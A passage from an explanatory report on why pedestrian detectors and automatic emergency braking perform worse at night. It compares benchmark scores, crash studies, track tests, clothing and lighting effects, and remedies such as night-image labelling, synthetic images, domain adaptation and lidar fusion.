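Tests within one collection of footage are a better guide. On BDD100K, the daytime-only detector of Yu and colleagues scored 23% lower on non-daytime images than on daytime ones. *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark drawn largely from BDD100K, with seven classes of road user. Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear days, scored 48.1 (mAP50, out of 100) on clear days and 34.4 on clear nights, a loss of 28%. The same type of detector lost a similar 30% on cars and people in the ACDC test, which suggests that most of that loss comes from nightfall rather than from the change of camera and country.

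However, fog lowered Faster R-CNN's score by a third in the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. ACDC's foggy scenes may therefore have been easy in other ways, which would hide some of the effect of the new camera and country.

Rain makes detectors much less accurate at night. Faster R-CNN scored 12.4 on rainy nights, 74% below its score on clear days. Its pedestrian score was 37.4 on clear nights and 11.6 on rainy ones, so a single score for "night" can hide a threefold difference.

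Stronger networks lose less accuracy at night. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors without any night images, using a method that gradually blurs and disturbs the network's internal features to imitate a change of conditions. They tried it on three detectors, each with a different backbone, which is the part that extracts features from the image.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Loss | Rainy night | Loss |
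|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 48.1 | 34.4 | 28% | 12.4 | 74% |
| New method, ResNet-50 | 50.9 | 31.2 | 39% | 16.7 | 67% |
| New method, ResNet-101 | 58.4 | 43.1 | 26% | 24.3 | 58% |
| New method, Swin-T | 64.2 | 53.1 | 17% | 33.4 | 48% |

With the same ResNet-101 backbone, the method raised daytime and clear-night scores by similar proportions, so the relative loss barely changed. Replacing the backbone with Swin-T, a transformer, reduced the loss to 17%. That detector scored 60.3 for pedestrians on clear nights, compared with 37.4 for the ordinary Faster R-CNN. A transformer did best here, which is another reason to attribute DETR's last place in the ACDC test to its training rather than to its being a transformer.

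### Segmentation and large pretrained models

Researchers have tested more kinds of network on night-time segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, than on night-time detection. The usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes such as road, sky and person. The networks below were all trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes recorded mainly in Germany, and none were trained on ACDC.

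| Network | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 20.6 | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| RobustNet | 24.3 | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| SIFR (CLIP and DINOv2) | 57.9 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

HRNet was among the best networks when Sakaridis and colleagues tested it in 2021. Trained on Cityscapes, it scored 80.4 on that dataset, but at night it did worse than DeepLabv2, an older network that scored 30.1. When they trained both networks on ACDC, HRNet did better, scoring 75.0 over all conditions compared with 55.3 for DeepLabv2. They suspect that powerful networks overfit to datasets such as Cityscapes. A manufacturer that chose a network by its daytime score could therefore pick one that does worse at night.

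In *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested SegFormer-B5, a transformer, on night-time images, and it scored 40.3. The best method that keeps adjusting the network during use raised this to 45.4.

The largest improvement has come from models pretrained on huge collections of images, which the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also credits with significant progress. SIFR, the network presented in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026), combines two of them: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Both stay unchanged while the rest of the network learns from Cityscapes. SIFR scores 57.9 at night, compared with 12.7 to 24.3 for the older convolutional networks in the same comparison.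 Its score is close to the 59.2 that DeepLabv3+ reached in 2021 after training on ACDC's own night images.

Night remains the hardest condition. RobustNet's night score is 32 points below its average for fog, rain and snow. SIFR narrows that gap to 20 points.

SIFR is also not strictly a daytime-trained model, because CLIP and DINOv2 learned from vast numbers of web images, which almost certainly include many taken at night. Its result may therefore reflect training on night images more than an ability to generalise from daytime ones. None of these studies tested chat-style multimodal models that answer questions about pictures, so it is unclear whether those would do better.

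Segmentation scores only loosely indicate how dangerous a network's errors are. The network that Lee and colleagues tested mistook sky for trees under street lamps at night. Such an error lowers the score as a missed pedestrian would, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Networks also lose points on ACDC for regions that nobody could have identified from the night image, because the labellers could consult a daytime picture of the same place.

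### Children, women and skin tone

At night, detectors miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight off-the-shelf detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child from their appearance, and the BDD100K images already had skin tone labels. The test covered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

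| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, both by day and at night. Size is a likely reason, since children take up fewer pixels and the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes.

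It is less clear that darkness widens the gap in miss rates between children and adults. The gap grew from 22 to 25 points, but the night figure for children is based on a sample of only 71 and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the increase could easily be chance. In relative terms, adults' miss rate rose more in darkness, doubling while the children's rose by half.

The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men. The night-time difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Women's smaller average height cannot explain this alone, because it would also affect detection by day. Clothing might explain it, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

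Detectors also varied widely around these averages. The four general-purpose ones missed between 7% and 19% of adults at night, while the four designed for pedestrians missed between 50% and 73%. The general-purpose detectors probably learned from more varied photographs, and the pedestrian detectors mostly from daytime streets. But Li and colleagues did not count false alarms, so a detector that draws more boxes looks better in this test than it should.

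*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier research in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often. Li and colleagues later found no significant average difference by day or at night, though at night detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often. The percentages imply a night sample of about 119 people with darker skin and 411 with lighter skin, too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points in either direction.

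*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found no disadvantage in detection for darker skin. It used FACET, a collection of photographs of people labelled for skin tone, and kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone label. In an analysis that included how dark the scene was, the detector did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections, which was higher for people with lighter skin. This difference could matter in a car, because a system that brakes only above a fixed confidence would discard more correct detections of people with darker skin.

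## How well do cars on the road detect pedestrians in the dark?

In US crash records, cars built between 2017 and 2020 with pedestrian AEB hit about a quarter fewer pedestrians than the same models without it, but AEB made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. Newer cars do better on test tracks. Some stop for a dummy in the dark every time, while others still hit it without braking.

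### Crash records by lighting

The figure of a quarter comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compares otherwise identical cars with and without pedestrian AEB in two ways, using models on which it was an optional extra.

One method counted police-reported pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). Because people who pay for the option may differ from people who do not, the analysis controlled for the driver's age and sex, the state, the calendar year and, according to IIHS (2022), the headlights' visibility rating. But insured years do not measure how far people drove or at what hours.

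Her other method, quasi-induced exposure, needs no mileage. It takes a type of crash that pedestrian AEB cannot affect and uses it as a stand-in for how much the cars were on the road. The reduction in pedestrian crashes is then

$$1 - \frac{P_1/C_1}{P_0/C_0}$$

where $P$ is the number of pedestrian crashes, $C$ is the number of these control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the system. The two methods gave similar results: 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 29% to 30% fewer that caused injuries.

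For nearly 650 of the roughly 1,500 crashes, Cicchino also had details of the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the system cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial lighting at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference in the dark without street lighting.

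Only a fraction of those 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Speed may also explain part of the result, since unlit roads often have high speed limits and the system also made no difference where the limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more.

Newer studies do not settle the question. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, linked the records of nine carmakers to police reports from 16 states. It found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The raw counts give a 26% reduction, but most of that apparent benefit disappeared when PARTS adjusted for differences such as the age of the car. Including cyclists may also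 have lowered the figure, because some of these systems recognise only pedestrians.

PARTS did not find that the benefit varied with the light. But its data included only 4,168 such crashes by cars with the system, and PARTS warns that this may be too few to detect a difference. Its rule for accepting a difference also requires much stronger evidence, in a sample this large, than the usual 5% significance test.

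Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, applied quasi-induced exposure to Swedish crashes. Their control crashes were those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. In darkness, cars with pedestrian AEB hit 166 pedestrians and had 283 control crashes, while cars without it hit 658 pedestrians and had 932 control crashes. The estimated reduction is

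$$1 - \frac{166/283}{658/932} = 16.9\%$$

with a margin of error of 17.9 percentage points either way. The true effect in darkness could therefore be zero, or as large as a third.

| Study | Cars | All conditions | Daylight | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | US, 2017–2020 | 25–27% fewer | 32% fewer | lit: 33% fewer; unlit: no difference |
| PARTS | US, 2015–2023 | 9% fewer | no difference by light found | no difference by light found |
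| Amin and colleagues | Sweden, 2012–2022 | 20% fewer | 20% fewer | 17% fewer (not significant) |

An earlier Swedish study found only 8% fewer pedestrian crashes overall and little or no effect in darkness, according to U.S. DOT's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024). Amin and colleagues suggest that better sensors may explain the improvement. However, their figure for darkness does not separate lit streets from unlit roads. Cicchino found a clear benefit on lit streets, so their result is compatible with hers even if the systems still do nothing on unlit roads.

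Amin and colleagues also compared how badly pedestrians were hurt. About 12% of those who reached hospital had serious injuries, whether or not the car had the system. The share should have been lower for cars with the system if it often braked too late to avoid a crash but early enough to soften it. Amin and colleagues suggest that the system prevented about one crash in five and had no effect on the rest. A detector that misses people outright would produce this pattern, but only 138 of the injured pedestrians had been hit by a car with the system, too few to rule out a moderate reduction in severity.

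Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* still cited IIHS's 27% figure in 2026. It also describes a newer study by IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, in which cars with a bundle of safety features had up to 39% fewer insurance claims. The 39% figure is not specific to pedestrians or darkness.

### Day and night on the test track

Track tests hold the speed and the pedestrian's path constant, so they isolate the effect of darkness better than crash records do. The AAA test described earlier, in which a dummy crossed the path of a car travelling at 40 km/h, covered three cars besides the Honda Accord. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy in five runs.

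| Car | Day | Night | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The night result of 60% is a large improvement over the 2019 versions of these four models, which neither warned the driver nor braked in any of 16 runs of the same AAA test. But five runs are too few to rate a single car precisely. A car that avoids the dummy 60% of the time would score five out of five in about one in 13 five-run tests.

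The Camry started braking about 12 m from the dummy by day and 13 m at night, so darkness did not delay its braking. The Accord started at about 11 m by day. At night it reacted in only three runs, starting between 6 and 10 m from the dummy. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow needs about 6.3 m to stop from 40 km/h. When the Accord started braking at 5.9 m, it hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

The Tesla did slightly worse by day than at night, but this had little to do with how well it detected the dummy. By day it warned the driver in all five runs, at least 23 m before the dummy, but never braked automatically. AAA's test drivers lifted off the accelerator at each warning, as the procedure required, and the electric motor's drag slowed the car enough to miss the dummy three times, by 14 to 22 cm. In the other two runs the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

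IIHS had found a similar spread between models three years earlier. For its first night-time ratings, it drove cars at up to 25 mph (40 km/h) toward a dummy crossing the road, and at up to 37 mph (60 km/h) toward one walking along the edge of the lane. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that 11 of 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, compared with 19 of the same 23 in daylight. The Camry received the highest rating and the Malibu no credit, and the Camry also did better than the Malibu in AAA's later test. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every test, on both low and high beams.

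### Low beams and high beams

More light from the car restores most of the lost performance. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs by 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. For each run, it calculated a brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid the dummy divided by the most the car can achieve. The car can still stop in time if this number is below 1.

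On average, the number stayed below 1 at speeds up to 67 km/h, both by day and at night with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h with low beams. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 67 km/h needs almost twice as much road to stop as one at 49 km/h.

These limits are optimistic because Kidd and colleagues left out every run in which the car did not brake. The limits show only how early a car reacts when it does react. The Accord's two night runs without braking would have been excluded.

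The result is consistent with both causes of night-time failure discussed earlier. High beams put more information into the image and also make it look more like the daytime images a model may have trained on, so comparing low beams with high beams cannot separate the two causes.

### Reflective clothing

Clothing separates them better, because it changes what a pedestrian looks like without making the road darker. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a crosswalk. They dressed it in black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs. Strips in those places help human drivers recognise a walking person by how the strips move. The crosswalk was unlit or had street lighting of 10 or 20 lux.

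Over 167 runs in total, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2% (one collision). These percentages average over an artificial mix of clothes and lighting, so they don't estimate how often the cars would hit real people.

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips, however bright the street lighting. The CR-V also did not slow for the dummy in the reflective jacket. The table shows how much of its speed the CX-5 lost before impact with its low beams on.

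| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with strips at the joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lack of light cannot easily explain the bottom row. At 20 lux, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for the dummy in black. With strips added, the rest of the dummy was just as well lit, but the car did not react. Glare from the strips might have disrupted the camera's exposure. But the CX-5 also slowed less for white clothing (34%) than for black at 20 lux, which again suggests that brightness was not the main problem. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline, and conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are "too brittle" to handle differences in how pedestrians look.

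A model trained mostly on daytime images could fail in this way, but so could one trained on plenty of night footage in which few people wore strips. Another possible explanation, suggested by Kidd and Spivey, is that testing with dummies of a standard appearance may encourage carmakers to tune their systems too narrowly to that appearance.

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent cloth. Kidd and Spivey did not test this combination, but AAA did, using a shirt and trousers that meet the strictest US standard for high-visibility clothing. In daylight, the cars performed no worse with the outfit. At night, the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of five runs with it, though it stopped twice for ordinary clothing. The Malibu and the Tesla did slightly better with the outfit than without it, and the Camry stopped every time. High-visibility clothing therefore appears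 to make some of these systems fail, including those in both Hondas in these two studies, but it does not do so in general.

### Driverless cars

There is little good evidence on how well driverless cars perform in the dark. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) estimated that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were about five times as high for cars with automated driving as for comparable human-driven cars. The estimate is based on few crashes, and dawn and dusk are brighter than night.

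In the largest independent comparison so far, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. But a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026).

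Waymo could have a larger share of its crashes in the dark than human drivers do and still have fewer of them per mile. The same report gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If 40% of Waymo's crashes and 25% of human drivers' happened in the dark (these shares are invented), Waymo would have 0.51 crashes in the dark per million miles driven at any hour, and human drivers would have 1.02. A taxi service may also do more of its driving in the evening than private motorists do, which would raise its share of crashes in the dark even if its sensors had no weakness there.

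Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how well cameras work in the dark, because its cars also carry radar and lidar (which measures distance with its own laser light), and neither depends on daylight.

### Rival explanations

The track tests show that many production cars do worse in the dark. Daytime training could be the reason, but so could the headlamps, the sensors or the rules for when to brake. Carmakers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how much of it came from night driving.

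The high-beam results show that headlights affect how well a given car detects pedestrians, but they do not explain why some cars do so much better than others. When IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness for its 2022 study, the two that did worst on low beams, a Honda CR-V and a Volvo XC40, both had headlights with IIHS's top rating. The Toyota C-HR did best on low beams, although IIHS rated its headlights poor.

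The choice of sensors doesn't explain the differences any better. One of the eight cars, a Volkswagen Taos, relied on radar alone and did equally well by day and at night, but it was the worst of the group by day. The best two at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better at night than the two that used cameras alone. One of those two was a 2019 Subaru Forester. The 2023 Forester that Kidd and Spivey tested almost never hit the dummy, and if it also had no radar, it was the only one of their three cars without it.

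Braking rules are harder to examine from outside. A car that brakes for a shadow can be hit from behind, so a carmaker may set it to brake only when the system is very confident. Amin and colleagues suspect that many systems are too cautious about braking for this reason. The Tesla's daytime runs show that a car can detect a pedestrian, warn the driver and still not brake. In one night run, the Malibu started braking 8.8 m from the dummy and hit it at 35 km/h. In another, it started at 8.9 m and stopped in time, so whatever went wrong in the failed run happened after the car had begun to react.

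Whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in the dark can also depend on the combination of its detector's training and its braking rule. If darkness lowers a detector's confidence in a real pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.6, a car with a braking threshold of 0.5 will still brake, but one with a threshold of 0.8 will not. Two carmakers with equally good detectors could therefore get opposite results on the same track.

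The cause matters less for judging what was technically possible. The Camry and the Malibu are midsize family cars of the same model year, but at night one stopped for the dummy in all five tests and the other in only one. An injured pedestrian's lawyers could use such a comparison as evidence that a safer design was available. Work vehicles also vary widely. IIHS (2026) gave most of the first vans and heavy pickups it tested weak ratings for crash avoidance, but gave two electric vans its top rating for avoiding pedestrians. NHTSA has since given carmakers more time to meet its braking standard, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026).

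None of these track tests measured how often a car brakes when nothing is in its way. A system that brakes at the slightest sign of a pedestrian would score very well against a dummy but might brake unnecessarily too often for drivers to tolerate on a real road. People drive the Camry and the Forester every day, so their false alarms are probably tolerable, but a fair comparison with the Malibu or the CR-V would need both test scores and false-braking rates.

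## What reduces the night-time failure, and what does it cost?

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on labelled night images, and the first few thousand bring most of the benefit. Synthetic images and domain adaptation mainly reduce the number of labelled night images needed. None of these methods can recover information the camera did not record. Capturing that information requires more light or another sensor.

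### Labelled night images

Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, separately on five sets of 40,000 BDD100K images. The first set contained only daytime images. Each later set had 5,000 more night images and 5,000 fewer daytime images than the one before, up to an even split. Xu tested all five detectors on night images alone, then repeated the experiment with synthetic night images added to each set.

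| Day images | Night images | Night mAP50 (out of 100) | With synthetic night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

The first 5,000 night images raised the score by 10.1 points, and the next 15,000 raised it by 3.6. Replacing one daytime image in eight with a night image therefore gave almost three quarters of the gain from an even split. Xu used the same random seed throughout, so the small differences lower in the table may be due to chance. The scores are averages over ten classes, including traffic lights, so they do not show how much the score for pedestrians rose.

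Xu gives no daytime scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on night images lowers them. The loss is probably small, because in the experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier, a detector trained on images from all hours scored only 1.1 points lower by day than one trained only on daytime images. Night images replaced daytime ones in both experiments, so a manufacturer that adds night images to its full daytime set may lose even less.

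The main expense is collecting and labelling night-time images. At a hypothetical $10 per image, labelling 5,000 would cost $50,000, which is little for a model that goes into hundreds of thousands of cars. Accurate labels are harder to get, because labellers make more mistakes on dark images. They can compare each one with a daytime picture of the same place, but that requires driving every route twice.

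Training on night images also helps only with the night-time conditions those images show. Ordinary street footage contains few people wearing reflective strips. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rain cut one detector's night-time pedestrian score by more than two thirds. If a team collects all its night images on dry, well-lit city streets, there will still be a distribution shift between those images and other night-time conditions.

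### Synthetic night images

Xu made the synthetic images with CycleGAN, a program that learns to turn day into night from two unmatched collections of photographs, here 8,284 taken by day and 4,386 at night. One network, $G$, redraws a daytime image as a night scene. A second network tries to tell the result from real night photographs, and $G$ trains to fool it. With no other constraint, $G$ could produce any convincing night scene, whatever the original showed. So a third network, $F$, turns the result back into a daytime image, and training adds a penalty for any difference from the original $x$:

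$$L_{cycle} = \lambda\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If every object stays where it was, engineers can reuse the daytime labels for the night version.

With no labelled night images, adding synthetic ones raised Xu's night score by 6.1 points, less than half the gain from an even split between day and night images. The benefit shrank to 2.4 points with 5,000 real night images and 0.2 points with 20,000. Synthetic images were most useful between those two amounts, where 10,000 real night images with synthetic ones added did as well as 20,000 without. The method reduces labelling, but it still requires driving at night to collect images, because CycleGAN was trained on thousands of real night photographs.

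The network that scores realism measures whether a picture looks like night, not whether every pedestrian is still in it. If $G$ darkens a pedestrian completely, the old label stays, and the detector learns to report people in empty black patches. If $G$ adds headlamps to an empty road because night photographs usually contain some, no label covers them, and training penalises the detector for reporting a car. Converting the picture back through $F$ gives only partial protection, because $G$ can leave traces that are too faint for a detector but sufficient for $F$ to restore the pedestrian. Xu found that the main objects generally survived, but some images had defects such as green noise in the sky.

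A simpler method imitates the physics of a camera and needs no training. Cui and colleagues multiply the brightness of a daytime image by a random number between 0.01 and 1, usually a low one. They convert the image to approximate raw sensor values, add shot noise and read noise, and convert it back. Then they overlay one of 7,000 collected lens flares. *2PCNet*, an earlier system, also blurs its images.

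Cui and colleagues measured the effect of each step within a larger system on BDD100K's night images. Darkening raised the score from 45.8 to 46.6, adding noise raised it to 48.2, and adding flare raised it to 48.9. Noise and flare together contributed almost three times as much as darkening. This method cannot add a car that wasn't there, but the noise can hide a pedestrian who is still labelled. It also dims the whole picture equally, whereas headlamps light the nearby road and leave the distance black.

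### Teacher-student training

Domain adaptation uses real night images without labels. The usual method trains two copies of a detector, a teacher and a student:

1. The student trains on labelled daytime images, and the teacher starts as a copy of it.
2. The teacher looks for objects in unlabelled night images. Boxes above a confidence threshold, for example 0.8, become pseudo-labels, which training treats as if a person had drawn them.
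3. The student trains on the night images with these pseudo-labels.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The update in step 4 is

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \varphi\,\theta_T + (1-\varphi)\,\theta_S$$

where $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ are the parameters of teacher and student and $\varphi$ is just below 1. The teacher is thus a running average of recent students, which makes it steadier than any one of them.

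A teacher model trained on daytime images can pass its missed detections on to the student. Suppose the teacher gives a pedestrian in a dark coat a confidence of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the pedestrian gets no pseudo-label. If the student then detects the pedestrian, training counts this as a false alarm and lowers the student's confidence. The next update carries the lower confidence over to the teacher, and after enough rounds neither model detects people in dark coats.

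Debiased Teacher, a system that Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, is meant to break this cycle. It cuts objects out of the artificially darkened daytime images, where the labels are known to be right, and pastes them into real night images. It also pastes objects from night images into the darkened ones. It gives priority to rare classes, so a class that makes up 1% of all objects is about 38 times as likely to be pasted as one that makes up 60%. Finally, the system restores a discarded box as a pseudo-label if the teacher's confidence is above 0.5 and the student predicts a closely overlapping box of the same class.

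The pedestrian at 0.6 could now get a label, but one at 0.3 still would not. The student's agreement with the teacher is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the teacher is an average of earlier versions of the student and tends to share their mistakes.

The table gives mAP50 on BDD100K's night images, out of 100. All three detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Average of nine classes | Person | Car | Motorcycle |
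|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled day images | 45.6 | 50.0 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| Labelled night images | 51.4 | 52.1 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Debiased Teacher | 51.4 | 52.8 | 63.2 | 45.7 |

Debiased Teacher, the system from Cui and colleagues, equals a detector trained on night labels when both averages are calculated with the same divisor. That is a good result for a system that used no night labels. The paper's printed averages of 41.1, 46.2 and 50.9 would put Debiased Teacher well ahead, but the first two appear to divide the sum of nine class scores by ten. Two earlier systems, ISP-Teacher and CoS, averaged 54.3 and 54.9 over the same nine classes, though with more night images and a different test set.

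Within that average, motorcycles gained 12.9 points and people gained 2.8, but cars lost 3.4, perhaps because the pasting favours rare classes and cars are the most common class.

Without its three additions, Debiased Teacher scored 45.8 on BDD100K, almost the same as the detector trained on daytime images. Plain teacher-student training therefore seems not to have improved the score there, although it added several points on two other datasets. On one of these, TDND, which includes heavy rain and snow, the full system raised the score for detecting people from 30.3 to 48.3. A detector trained on labelled night images reached 42.1, but without the daytime images that Debiased Teacher also used.

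The training took 27,971 unlabelled night images and three consumer graphics cards, so it was cheap by a carmaker's standards. But Cui and colleagues needed 3,929 labelled night images to test whether it had worked, not far short of the 5,000 that gave Xu's detector most of its improvement. A manufacturer that plans to test its detector at night has to pay for night labels anyway, which weakens the case for training without them.

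### Adaptation during use

A car could also keep adjusting its model as it drives, usually by running the same teacher-student cycle on live images. In the test by Lee and colleagues described earlier, such methods raised a segmentation network's night score by up to five points.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*, describe a system that stops adapting at night, which they built for a 2023 competition on simulated driving. They believe the gap between day and night is too large to adapt across, and that a model that keeps adapting to such large changes may lose what it originally learned. A separate classifier therefore labels each frame as day or night. By day, the system combines an adapting detector with two others. At night, it uses a fixed detector trained on darkened daytime images.

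The complete system raised average precision over all conditions from 47.1 to 49.4. The classifier and the night detector account for only 0.4 points of that gain, less than the 0.7 points from randomly resetting a tenth of the adapting model's parameters to their original values. These two components may help more on night images alone, but a gain of 0.4 points overall is weak evidence that switching works better than adapting.

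The classifier was right 94.5% of the time, so it mislabelled about one frame in 18. If these errors cluster in borderline light, such as at dusk, the car could use the wrong detector for many frames in a row.

*Continual Adaptation* (2025) generates some of the detector's parameters to suit the conditions in the image. In one rainy night scene, its detector recognised a bus that an earlier method had taken for a car, but one scene is not enough to measure the improvement.

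Adapting the model during use requires extra computing power in every car. It also takes time, so a driver who turns from a lit street onto an unlit road may meet a pedestrian before the model has adjusted. Once adapted, the model is no longer exactly the one the manufacturer tested.

### More light and other sensors

High beams are the cheapest source of extra information, since every car has them. In the IIHS runs described earlier, cars typically braked early enough at speeds up to 67 km/h with high beams, compared with 49 km/h without them. However, high beams dazzle other drivers. Adaptive beams, which US rules have allowed since 2022, dim only the part that points at another vehicle, but a pedestrian beside an oncoming car may be standing in the dimmed part.

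A thermal camera needs no light because it picks up body heat. It works less well on a hot night, when the road and the pedestrian are at similar temperatures, and it has to be mounted outside the windscreen because glass blocks the radiation it measures. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed directly, but it gives only a coarse outline, and a person returns a weaker echo than a car. These limits may be why the radar-only Volkswagen Taos did so poorly in IIHS's daytime test.

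Lidar uses its own laser light and also measures the three-dimensional shape of objects. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that it works the same at midnight as at noon. But dark clothing reflects less of the laser light, so lidar can't detect a person wearing it from as far away.

Lidar used to be too expensive for ordinary cars. *特斯拉FSD入华挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that it cost US$75,000 in 2015–16 and is now standard on two Chinese models priced at 80,000 to 90,000 yuan (about US$12,000 to 13,400).

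Lidars from Hesai, a large Chinese manufacturer, sold for an average of about 1,340 yuan (US$200) each in the third quarter of 2026. This figure is the lidar division's revenue of 978 million yuan (刘, 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*) divided by the 729,673 units shipped, according to the company's own announcement (禾赛科技, 2026, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*). The average includes lidars for robots and excludes the cost of fitting the sensor to a car and processing its data. Carmakers rarely disclose what they pay for radar, thermal cameras or better headlamps, so their costs are hard to compare.

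### When a camera makes lidar worse

A second sensor helps only if the software combines the two well. Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026), in *UP-Fuse*, tested this with four networks that label every lidar point and group the points into objects. They trained two versions of each network on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes, one using lidar alone and one using lidar and cameras, and tested both on 15 night scenes. The score, panoptic quality, is

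$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{TP} IoU_i}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of regions the network found correctly, $FP$ the number of false ones, $FN$ the number it missed, and $IoU_i$ the overlap between a found region and the true one. The table multiplies it by 100. For comparison, the last column gives the camera's effect on the full validation set, for networks trained on all scenes.

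| Network | Lidar alone, night | With cameras, night | Camera's effect, night | Camera's effect, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 63.1 | 60.0 | −3.1 | +3.9 |
| LCPS | 63.3 | 60.6 | −2.7 | +6.4 |
| IAL | 65.6 | 63.5 | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| UP-Fuse | 64.2 | 64.3 | +0.1 | +5.8 |

Three of the four networks did worse at night with cameras than when trained on lidar alone. The versions with cameras had learned to rely on them in daylight and still did so in the dark. Those three networks' scores fell further on countable objects such as people and cars, by 5.1, 4.8 and 2.4 points, while the fourth network, UP-Fuse, gained 1.0.

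UP-Fuse learns when to distrust the camera. During training it makes a damaged copy of each image, for example by changing the brightness or blanking out the picture, and runs both versions through the same fixed image network. The distance $d$ between the two sets of features shows how much the damage matters. A small extra network learns to predict $d$ from the damaged version alone, so it can also do so on the road, where no clean version exists. The system converts the prediction into an uncertainty score,

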